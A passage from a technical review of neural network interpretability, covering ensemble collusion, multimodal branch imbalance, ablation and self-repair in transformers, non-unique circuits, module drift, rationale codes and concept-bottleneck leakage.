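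Özdogan and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on learner collusion as an explanation. The results do show that a joint loss isn't harmful in itself. But the same network processes every recording, in no particular order, so it can't compensate in the simplest way, by giving one recording a permanent offset of −7 and another +7. The comparison with single-recording training also changes more than the loss, since one method averages scores and the other averages probabilities.

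Weak members don't prove that an ensemble was trained jointly, either. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) describes a model for tabular data whose 32 members share most of their weights, but whose predictions are trained separately. The members were individually weak and overfitted, yet their average was strong. *TabLoRA* (2026) similarly averages the members' losses during training and averages their outputs only at prediction time.

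Jeffares and colleagues tried to stop members from relying on each other by dropping random members during joint training. This reduced diversity, but each member learned from less data and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit. Training each member partly on its own loss has worked better, though the best weight for that loss varies with the task and the size of the members.

### Image and audio branches

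Many models that combine video and sound have a separate branch for each, both trained on one shared loss. The branches receive different inputs, but these often contain some of the same information. In a video of a barking dog, for example, both the images and the sound indicate that a dog is present.

Suppose a model adds the outputs of an audio branch and a video branch to reach a target of 10, and either input alone would be enough. Both branches start at 0, and the audio branch learns ten times as fast. Learning stops once the total is right, so the audio branch finishes at about 9.1 and the video branch at about 0.9. The video branch contributes little, but it has no error for the audio branch to cancel. The split reflects how fast each branch learns, not how informative its input is.

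*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes this kind of explanation for real models and calls it the "greedy learner hypothesis". It found that models consistently used some types of input more than others, and attributed this to differences in learning speed. *Mitigating Sample-Level Imbalance via Probabilistic Separation for Adaptive Multimodal Fusion* (2025) describes an example in which the audio loss gradually converged while the visual loss stayed high.

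The easiest way to see a branch's weakness is to compare the branch with a model trained on the same input alone. In *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), the visual part of an audio-visual model was worse than a visual-only model throughout training, and the gap was smaller for the audio part. The audio branch can also be the weaker one. *G²D* (2025) reports that joint training suppressed video on CREMA-D and VGGSound but left audio underused on AV-MNIST.

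These comparisons don't always show that useful information was lost. If the audio branch supplies everything that the two inputs share, the video branch needs to learn only what is left, and it may score poorly alone without harming the combined prediction. The evidence is stronger when the whole model does worse than one trained on a single input, because training with the shared loss has then left available information unused. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022) traces such cases to different rates of convergence.

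The same paper adjusts each branch's training as it proceeds, so that the faster one doesn't dominate. *PMR* (2022) objects that slowing the stronger branch doesn't directly help the weaker one, and tries to speed up the weaker one instead. *G²D* trains the joint model using teacher models that were each trained on one input. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), adjusting gradients may not be enough, because if the model learns from only one input early on, that can leave a lasting bias.

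The practical reason to balance the branches is robustness. A model that learned to recognize dogs almost entirely by sound will do badly when the microphone fails, even if its camera shows the dog clearly.

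## Removing a component to measure its contribution

Covering a model's microphone shows how much the model depends on its audio branch. Researchers run similar tests inside trained networks by removing, or ablating, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or an expert. They run the network again on the same input without retraining it and record how the output changes. This change, the removal effect, is one measure of the component's contribution. It depends on what the other components can do and on what the researchers put in the removed component's place.

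### Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values

Let v(S) be a system's success when only the components in the set S are working. The leave-one-out effect of component i is the success lost when i alone stops working:

v(all) − v(all except i)

With m components, there are m! orders in which to add them, so the Shapley value of i, its average marginal contribution, is

φᵢ = (1/m!) × sum over all orders of [v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i)]

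*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this formula to divide credit among attention heads, but the credit is for the success of a separate classifier rather than that of the language model.

The table applies both measures to two components, A and B, in the cases described earlier, where either is enough or both are needed.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
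| Success with neither working | 0 | 0 |
| Success with only A working | 1 | 0 |
| Success with only B working | 1 | 0 |
| Success with both working | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The component added first gets all the credit when either one is enough, and the component added last gets it all when both are needed. Each component comes first in one order and last in the other, so its average credit is ½ in both systems.

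Neither measure reveals the structure by itself. A component that does nothing also has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and two components that each independently supply half of the success also have Shapley values of ½. With only two components, an analyst who has both measures can reconstruct the whole table, because the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out effect and what the component achieves alone. Larger systems need more measurements. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that researchers often use for such tests, has 144 attention heads, so a full table would have 2¹⁴⁴ rows (about 2 × 10⁴³).

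Whether an experiment starts with an intact or a damaged network also affects which structures it can find. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), damaging components of an intact network finds every member of a group that must work together, but can miss some members of a group in which any one is enough. Restoring components in a damaged network can instead miss some members of a group that must work together.

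### What to put in the component's place

Later layers still need some input in place of the ablated component's output. Zero ablation gives them zeros, mean ablation gives them the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation gives them the component's output on a different input.

Suppose a component adds 5 to a score on almost every input. Zero ablation lowers the score by 5, while mean and resample ablation hardly change it. Both results are correct because zero ablation measures the component's whole output, while the other two measure only the part that varies between inputs. Similarly, a shape function's variation matters more than its constant.

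*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a real case of this. A small language model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, and Yavuz ablated 12 neurons chosen for their effect on its answers. Zeroing them cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The chosen neurons' effects also added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions. But mean and resample ablation of the same neurons did almost nothing, because their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied from their averages by only about 0.12. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of holding information about any particular capital.

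Zero ablation can also reverse a signal instead of just removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such values on a scale that runs from +1 at the neuron's normal value to −1 at its value for the opposite statement. For a true statement, an activation of 4 is 0 on this scale, which means the signal is gone. An activation of zero is −2, so zeroing this neuron would signal "false" more strongly than a false statement does. Mean ablation is near 0 on the scale on average, but it can also be far from 0 on individual prompts.

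The choice of ablation method matters less for components that contribute heavily to one particular prediction. When Oskin (2026) removed such components in *Through the Looking Glass*, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points across the three kinds of ablation.

### Reading the output as a sum

A transformer also allows researchers to measure contributions without removing anything. From the final running total of its components' outputs, the network computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit. If oₖ is the output of component k, u is a fixed direction belonging to the token, and s is a number that depends on the size of the final total, then

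logit of the token = (1/s) × (o₁·u + o₂·u + o₃·u + …)

The normalization step divides by s. When s is held fixed, the logit is an exact sum in which each term is one component's direct contribution.

These terms leave out any effect that a component has through later ones. Suppose component A detects that a sentence is about France, and component B adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" when it receives that signal from A. If A has no direct effect on that logit, the direct contributions of A and B are 0 and 5, although removing either component lowers the logit by 5.

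Oskin traced an example in which a model predicted the word "have". The one component whose removal changed the prediction was part of an attention head near the bottom of the network. This component fed a unit in a much later layer, which fed the unit that promoted "have" most strongly. The early component's own output did not favour "have".

Oskin measured how common such problems are in a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, treating each feed-forward unit and each attention channel (one of the 64 numbers that a head computes) as a component. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct contributions lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions. Direct contributions also overstated the importance of late layers. The later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components from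 the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

Direct credit was still informative about individual components. Among components credited with helping to predict a token, the share of credit correlated at 0.60 with how much the token's score fell when the component was deleted. The score fell by about a third of a logit for components with less than 5% of the credit and by over two logits for those with more than 15%.

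The number of components that seem to matter depends on how an analyst treats contributions that cancel out. In Oskin's model, the contributions against the predicted token typically totaled twenty times the size of the net result. The top 53 components by signed contribution were enough to reach 90% of the net result, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored took 23,971 components, about half of the network.

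*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tries to recover indirect effects by passing credit back from each component to the earlier ones that fed it. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, its scores for the strength of these connections ranked components within each layer much as ablation did, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. However, components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, even those without the task under study. Comparing each prompt with a matched one that lacked the task exposed this problem, because credit fell sharply for components known to perform the task but hardly changed for the first layer.

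### Self-repair

Oskin's removals did less damage than the direct contributions predicted because the remaining components changed their outputs, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named one form of it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Their model had 32 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, ablating one part at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then compared the direct contributions of all later parts before and after the ablation.

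Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the logit lost to the ablation.

The feed-forward response can occur without any component taking over another's function. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

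Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many later heads in several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the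 head's direct contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair came from normalization. Suppose a logit is 10 and a head directly supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the final total enough that normalization scales everything else up by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02, or about 9.69. It falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treated this as a rough figure.

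They also found that a few neurons often did much of the remaining repair, mostly by subtracting less, as in the feed-forward example. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. A more speculative explanation is that each layer acts to reduce the error left in the current guess, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

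### Counterweights that were already there

Later experiments challenge the idea that components respond to damage at all. Ahmad and colleagues varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A component that switches on only after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal becomes weak enough, then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to it:

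contribution = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal on the scale from +1 to −1, and a and γ are constants. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

The researchers tested this on true-or-false judgements of factual statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured 81 later components, mostly far smaller than an attention head. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions fairly well at two strengths in between.

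These results are good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of opposition that already existed. But they come from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because replacing a head's whole output tends to shrink the final total, while moving one or two neurons between two natural values doesn't necessarily shrink it.

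In a standard test of self-repair, GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had already identified three attention heads that copy the right name and eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads. This changed the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

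Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, direct influence and leave-one-out effect as an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the backups no longer stood out.

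The equation allows both dormant backups and standing counterweights. If a = 2 and γ = −2, a component contributes nothing at full signal and 2 when the signal is gone. In the same name task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

Self-repair also appears to weaken as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated name-copying heads in six models trained on the same data and split the result exactly:

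loss at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − net response of other components − change in normalization

They compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Repaired | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

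The smaller model did slightly better after the damage. Before the damage, some of its heads lowered the right name's advantage by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so the damage could remove much more of this opposing effect. A leave-one-out test would therefore badly underestimate the copying heads' contribution in the smaller model and measure it more accurately in the larger one. A second model family showed a similar trend, but only for this task.

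Components often counteract each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on ordinary text and found that, in five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. This pattern appeared only later in training. It was absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so it can't explain every case of self-repair.

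Some behaviours have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits (small groups of connected components) that distinguish animate from inanimate things. It removed the circuit from each of four models and searched for a replacement, but found almost none. The search looked only for compact backups, so a more diffuse one could still exist.

### More than one circuit

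If several groups of components can produce the same behaviour, a successful explanation may be one of many. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in an exclusive-or network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each. To interpret a circuit, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its steps. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or and found neurons that matched each one perfectly, even when they changed the intermediate values. They found 159 such matches in all.

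When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These counts probably overstate how different the explanations are, since adding an idle neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But there is evidence of real alternatives in language models too. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions. One required going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about the film's main character usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

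Across the models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs another test.

Oskin looked for sets of components that could produce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. A typical set had only eight components. Starting the search from a different place often led to a different set, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common.

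This may help explain why automated searches give unstable results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit a search finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and concluded that circuits can differ because each is sampled from many that do the same thing. So two researchers could publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making an error.

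### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and steer a model's behaviour. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, without having to decide which is the real one.

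The reply works better for some goals than for others. If someone wants to change an answer by copying in activations, as Yavuz did, one small set of neurons may be enough. But if a developer wants to delete a dangerous ability that either of two circuits can produce, deleting one circuit will not be enough, even if an explanation based on that circuit perfectly predicts the intact model's behaviour. An auditor who receives a single circuit as evidence has the same problem.

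Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this. Méloux and colleagues found that size did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good candidate. They see more promise in requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. In the two-circuit example, that requirement would reveal the second circuit.

A system is redundant when it has several circuits that can do the same job. This is a different problem from non-identifiability, where the evidence and assumptions leave more than one explanation possible. In the system where either A or B is enough, the components are redundant, but someone who has measured success in all four conditions knows exactly how success depends on them. At the firm where age and experience always differ by 22, pay may depend on experience alone, without any redundancy, but no one can tell from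 the records which feature matters.

The two problems often occur together. A dormant backup makes a network redundant, and tests on the intact network can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component. Removing the main component first makes it possible to tell them apart, but the network is still redundant.

The results of Méloux and colleagues also show both problems. The 85 working circuits in one network partly reflect redundancy, which their experiments measured directly. The hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are a problem of identification. More experiments on that circuit would not narrow them down, because the researchers already knew every weight and could compute every activation. They would need a stricter rule for what counts as a valid interpretation.

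## Modules that drift from their assigned job

Interpreting a network after training is difficult, so some developers assign each part a job beforehand. For example, one module should find objects and another should count them. But a module may not learn its assigned job, because training on the final answer rewards any division of labour that gets the answer right.

Suppose a photograph shows five cars, two of them red, and a network has to count the red ones.

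| | Output of "find cars" | Output of "keep the red ones" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules follow their labels | All five cars | The two red cars | 2 |
| Modules have drifted | The two red cars | The same two cars | 2 |

Both versions give the right answer, but reusing modules across questions offers some protection against drift. If "find cars" is also used to count all the cars in other photographs, returning only red ones will cause errors. This protection works only if the module's input doesn't reveal which question is being answered.

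### Finding and counting

A neural module network translates a sentence into a small program and runs each step with its own neural module. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) tested whether such modules do what their names suggest. Its main dataset, NLVR2, pairs a sentence with two images, and the network must decide whether the sentence is true of them. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and compares the two numbers.

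The researchers supplied the correct programs, so any faults had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, experts marked the objects each module should have selected. The faithfulness score in the table combines the share of a module's selections that were correct with the share of the correct objects it selected. A perfect score is 1, but no model could score above 0.89 because of the candidate boxes available to the modules.

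| Counting module and training | Answers correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter that also sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple sum of the earlier module's probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter with no image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

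The most accurate of these networks was the least faithful, because its counter had access to the image features and could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though "find" had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't bypass the earlier modules this way, but it makes other mistakes. If 20 boxes each have a 5% probability, it counts one object, which may not exist.

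The modules could also drift because of context. Modern language models represent each word using the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. "Find" can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. Keeping the other words out of the module's input raised faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Removing a module can also change what the others do. Subramanian and colleagues trained a second network to answer questions about written passages. When they removed its sorting and comparison modules, "find touchdowns" had to pick out the longest touchdown itself in a question about the longest one. The remaining modules became less faithful, but the answers got only slightly worse.

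### A private code between selector and predictor

Some text classifiers consist of a selector, which picks a few words from a text, and a predictor, which receives only those words. The selected words, called the rationale, are supposed to explain the prediction. Developers usually train the two parts together, rewarding accurate predictions and short rationales.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example of how this arrangement can fail badly. The selector classifies the text itself, then picks the first word if the text is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position alone. The rationale is short and the predictions are perfect, but the selected word may be one like "the", which gives no evidence for the label.

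Signs of such a code appeared in an experiment on beer reviews. A standard selector tended to pick colour words, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown", when predicting whether a reviewer liked a beer's appearance. Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good review and others to signal a bad one. Predictions from the selected words were 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole review. This evidence is only suggestive, because colour may also affect what people think of a beer.

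A further experiment provides stronger evidence. Its selector first predicts the label from the whole review and then chooses about eight words as the rationale. A separate classifier, trained on the words left out, should do poorly if the rationale contains the real evidence.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
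| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the label first, with a penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicted the label first produced poor rationales, which accuracy alone would not have exposed. It nearly matched the 87.1% accuracy of a classifier that read everything, but its rationales left behind more usable evidence than randomly chosen words did. The predictor must therefore have been getting the label from the selector's choice of words.

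The penalty in the last row makes the selector choose words so that the classifier does badly on the remaining text. It removed most of the problem and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The researchers also showed people the words left out and asked them to guess the sentiment. People were right 63.5% of the time with the standard selector and 58.0% with the penalized one. A rate of 50% would mean that no clues remained.

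The penalty controls which words the selector leaves out, but not how the predictor uses the words it gets. A selector could choose every informative word and add a comma whenever the review is positive. The rationale would pass the test, but the predictor could still rely on the comma.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people understand, such as "has a red wing", and then predicts a label, such as a bird's species, from the scores. A person can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. Training usually rewards accurate concept scores as well as accurate labels, so the model's two parts have more supervision than the modules and selectors above.

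The scores can still carry hidden information, an effect researchers call leakage, because they are usually numbers between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.91 and 0.98 both mean that the wing is probably red, but the final part of the model can learn to associate them with different species.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which leakage is easy to prove. Three independent quantities can each be positive or negative, and the label is 1 if at least two are positive. The model had concept labels for only two of them. When those two have different signs, the label depends entirely on the third, so predicting the label from the two labeled concepts alone gives an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two labeled concepts also encoded information about the third. Each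 score predicted the third quantity's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

A spare, unlabelled unit added to capture the missing concept did not consistently learn it, and sometimes held information about the labelled concepts.

A module's outputs can carry unintended information even without joint training. Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a concept model to recognize the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using images that contained neither, so both correct scores were zero for every image. They then froze this model and trained a second network to predict from its two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct scores would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69% by using slight variations in the model's scores that depended on the shape of each digit.

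### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the information in a concept's score with the information in its true value. For concept i,

leakage about the task = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the score, cᵢ the true value and y the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with three signs, the true sign of one quantity removes about 19% of the uncertainty about the label. If its score revealed the label completely, the leakage would be 0.81. A second measure makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts, to detect scores that reveal too much about each other.

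Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and label accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model did as well as a final part trained on true concepts from the start. The second fell 30 percentage points short because it had learned to rely on information in the original scores that the replacement removed.

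Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure gave high values even for models that could not leak. The new measure is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't precisely predict what a correction will do. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when concepts were missing, when the final part was too simple for the task and when training gave too little weight to the concepts. Increasing that weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

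Other researchers have proposed different measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the label, and checks whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true values do. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use information theory in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

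A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed the task leakage of four designs, training each once. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM predicts the label directly from the image and doesn't need the concepts to do so, so training puts little pressure on them to carry extra information. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also distinguishes concept scores that are wrong from scores that leak. Either problem can occur without the other, so an auditor has to check for both.

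### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage, because real datasets rarely have labels for every concept that matters. A model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts can't use the other information in the image. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 labelled concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's.

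The second model was also trained to predict the label with all the concept scores replaced by their true values, which made it responsive to corrections. To see whether it used concepts normally, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the model that prevented leakage. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the model that prevented leakage. Without the extra training, only two matched.

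This is good evidence that the labelled concepts kept a similar role, but it doesn't show how much of each prediction they explain. Five hundred smaller weights can together have a large effect, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage would also give partial explanations and would make many more mistakes.

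The argument is weaker when a person corrects only some of the concepts. Suppose a model adds two concept scores whose true values are 1 and 0, so the correct total is 1. If the model's scores are 0.4 and 0.6, the errors cancel. Correcting only the first score raises the total to 1.6. Correcting both brings it back to 1, so a test that replaces every score would not reveal the problem.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger in models with unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the unlabelled units should hold the information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information should stay in its score. Verghese and colleagues prove that even if a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first, correcting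 a concept can make its predictions worse by any amount. The correction changes the concept score but not the unlabelled units, and the final part of the model may respond wrongly to the new combination.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that they are common, and Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions alone don't guarantee useful corrections. The experiments matter more in practice. Training with every concept corrected reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. Partial correction is the more realistic test, because people reviewing a model with hundreds of concepts will usually correct only a few. Adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging, while preserving accuracy.

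### When the right modules are known

With real data, the ideal division of labour is often unclear. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from known rules. In one task the input was a pair of numbers and a rule label, and each rule combined the numbers with different weights. The network had as many modules as rules, from 2 to 32, and ideally each module would learn one rule.

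The researchers trained about 20,000 models, including single networks, modular networks that learned how to distribute the work, and modular networks that always sent each rule to its own module. The last design usually performed best, especially with many rules. Modular networks that learned the distribution were only slightly better than single networks. Some of their modules went almost unused while others handled several rules, and this worsened as the number of rules grew. Letting only the rule label determine the distribution helped a little but did not produce full specialization.

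The modules failed to specialize partly because each one received the rule label as well as the numbers. A large enough module could therefore learn every rule, and a network of generalists could give the same answers as a network of specialists. But the specialists learned faster and performed better, so training missed a better solution that the network could represent. A shortage of data can't explain this, because every training step used new examples.

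Mittal and colleagues also tested assigning work to the modules at random. This used all the modules equally but produced no specialization, so equal use is not evidence that modules have distinct jobs. The networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each model. The results still show that dividing a network into modules is not enough to make them specialize.

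### Tying a part to its job

The most direct remedy is to train a module on the output it should produce. For their network that answers questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues used simple rules to generate target outputs for the modules that find numbers and dates. The average error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without targets also improved, probably because they now had to work with modules that performed their assigned tasks.

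This supervision also helped the network answer new kinds of question. When the researchers trained it on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than", the answer score was 32.3 without the additional targets and 78.3 with them. The image networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful one tended to generalize best, so a module that does its labelled job doesn't necessarily make the whole system more reliable.

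Supervision also can't guarantee that an output contains nothing extra. For example, information about the label can leak into concept scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on this leakage. The penalty also reduced the information that concepts carried about each other, although it did not target this.

Another option is to train the parts separately. In a concept model, the final part can be trained on the true concept values instead of the scores, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the scores. The model that identified 47.6% of birds was trained this way, so this method can greatly reduce accuracy when important concepts are missing. Training the parts at different times is not enough. In the experiment with 4s and 5s, the concept model was finished before the second network started learning, but the second network was trained on its scores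 and could use any information they contained.

Developers can also teach a module its job first and then train the whole network on final answers. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained "find" and "filter" on another image dataset that labelled the correct objects. After the later training, faithfulness was 0.36, compared with 0.28 without pretraining, and accuracy was the same. The pretraining therefore had some lasting effect, although nothing in the later training was designed to preserve it. A module can also keep doing its job on common inputs but fail on rare ones. Even in the most faithful version, which also hid the context of words, "find" scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins.

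*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, error signals normally flow back through the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies these signals by a mask that the developer chooses for each example, where a 1 lets the signal through and a 0 blocks it. The developer can therefore make examples about one subject update only one region.

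In the system of two outputs that must total 10, joint training from zero gives 5 and 5. If the developer uses a mask to block all updates to the second output, training gives 10 and 0, so the developer's choice of mask determines the split.

The mask only stops the selected examples from updating the blocked region. Other examples can still teach that region the same skill. If they raise the second output to 3, the first will fall to 7 the next time the routed examples appear. Routing can also reduce accuracy if the chosen region is too small for the task. To check that a skill has stayed in its region, a developer would need to remove the region and test whether the skill disappears, including on inputs unlike the routed examples.

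### Learning one part without disturbing another

In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) argue that separate modules aren't enough if their updates depend on each other. They imagine a restaurant where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If contaminated meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does.

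Their criterion applies this idea to learning algorithms. Let x be the record of a run, f the current parts and δ₁ to δ_T the updates. Learning is modular if the parts start out independent and, at every step,

I(δ₁, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

up to a small constant. Here I measures shared information in terms of the length of computer programs. Once x and f are known, knowing one update must not make it possible to describe another more briefly. This can't be computed directly, so Chang and colleagues inspect the structure of the algorithm instead. If the updates share a hidden intermediate quantity, the algorithm fails.

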